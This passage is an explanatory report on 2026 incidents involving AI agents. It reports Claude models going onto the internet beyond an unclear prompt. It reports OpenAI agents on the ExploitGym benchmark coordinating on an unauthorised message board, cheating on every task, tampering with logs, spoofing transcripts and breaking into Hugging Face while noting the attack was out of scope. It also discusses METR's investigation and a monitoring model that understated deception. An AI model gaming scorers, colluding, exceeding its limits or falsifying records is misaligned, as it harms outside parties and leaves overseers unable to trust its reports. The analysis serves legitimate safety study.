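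Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and says it saw no evidence of any model pursuing a goal of its own. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems were off limits. This is plausible, but Anthropic is judging its own models, and the report describes no rerun with a corrected prompt. Anthropic says it is discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

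Researchers could check the claim by restarting copies of the runs in a sealed environment and varying what they tell the model about whether the target is real and whether it may attack. A model that attacks only when it has permission probably misunderstood its task, while one that attacks a target it accepts as real and off limits has different priorities. The models might doubt what the researchers tell them, though, because the original prompt was wrong.

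Anthropic also warns against comparing the three models too closely. They faced different situations, and the newest may have stopped because its evidence was clearer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In another incident in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. The opening of their report appears in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

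OpenAI was supposed to have kept the agents apart. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack. These counts come from records, but the agents' motive is inferred, and accounts of it differ.

The Decoder reported OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR's investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. The agents had little reason to steal answers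 they could already produce, so METR's explanation fits the sequence of events better.

The agents may have been wrong about how their answers would be scored. According to the benchmark's public materials, an answer does not count if an agent reached it by an unintended route, so the agents had reason to expect a check for this, but OpenAI may have been using a version without one. If someone had truthfully told them that any correct answer would pass, they might have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, though they would probably still have cheated. Correcting this belief could have prevented the damage without changing their goal.

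Correcting a belief about the rules would probably have done less. Khursheed and colleagues report that the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. This is hard to explain as a misunderstanding and suggests that the agents put passing the evaluation above staying within their limits. It does not show that they wanted to harm Hugging Face or had any aim beyond the test. Training that rewards high scores regardless of how a model gets them could produce the same behaviour.

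Agents on the same message board also acted differently. About 500 did not join the attack, and at least one noticed what another agent was doing, called it malicious and stayed out of it. If we treat joining as a pass-or-fail result, a participation rate of 58% gives an error-incoherence of 42%, but that would be a poor description of an attack that hundreds of agents had planned together. The agents also influenced one another, so they were not independent attempts. The attack fits another conclusion of Hägele and colleagues, who say their results make it relatively more important to study models that exploit flaws in how people score them.

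According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. The investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed to want to hide from people, so the agents may have falsified records mainly to deceive the automatic scorer. But the evidence about motive comes largely from what the agents wrote, and an agent that wanted to mislead people could also have written misleading reasoning.

There were too many transcripts for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read them. The model sometimes described plainly deceptive acts too mildly, and it belonged to the same family as one of the models in the incident. OpenAI also limited the period the investigators could study and could redact their report. The investigators say that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

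The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, including the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. For the attack on Hugging Face, an obvious experiment would be to give the same agents accurate information about the scorer and see whether they still attacked. METR could not do this with the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either.
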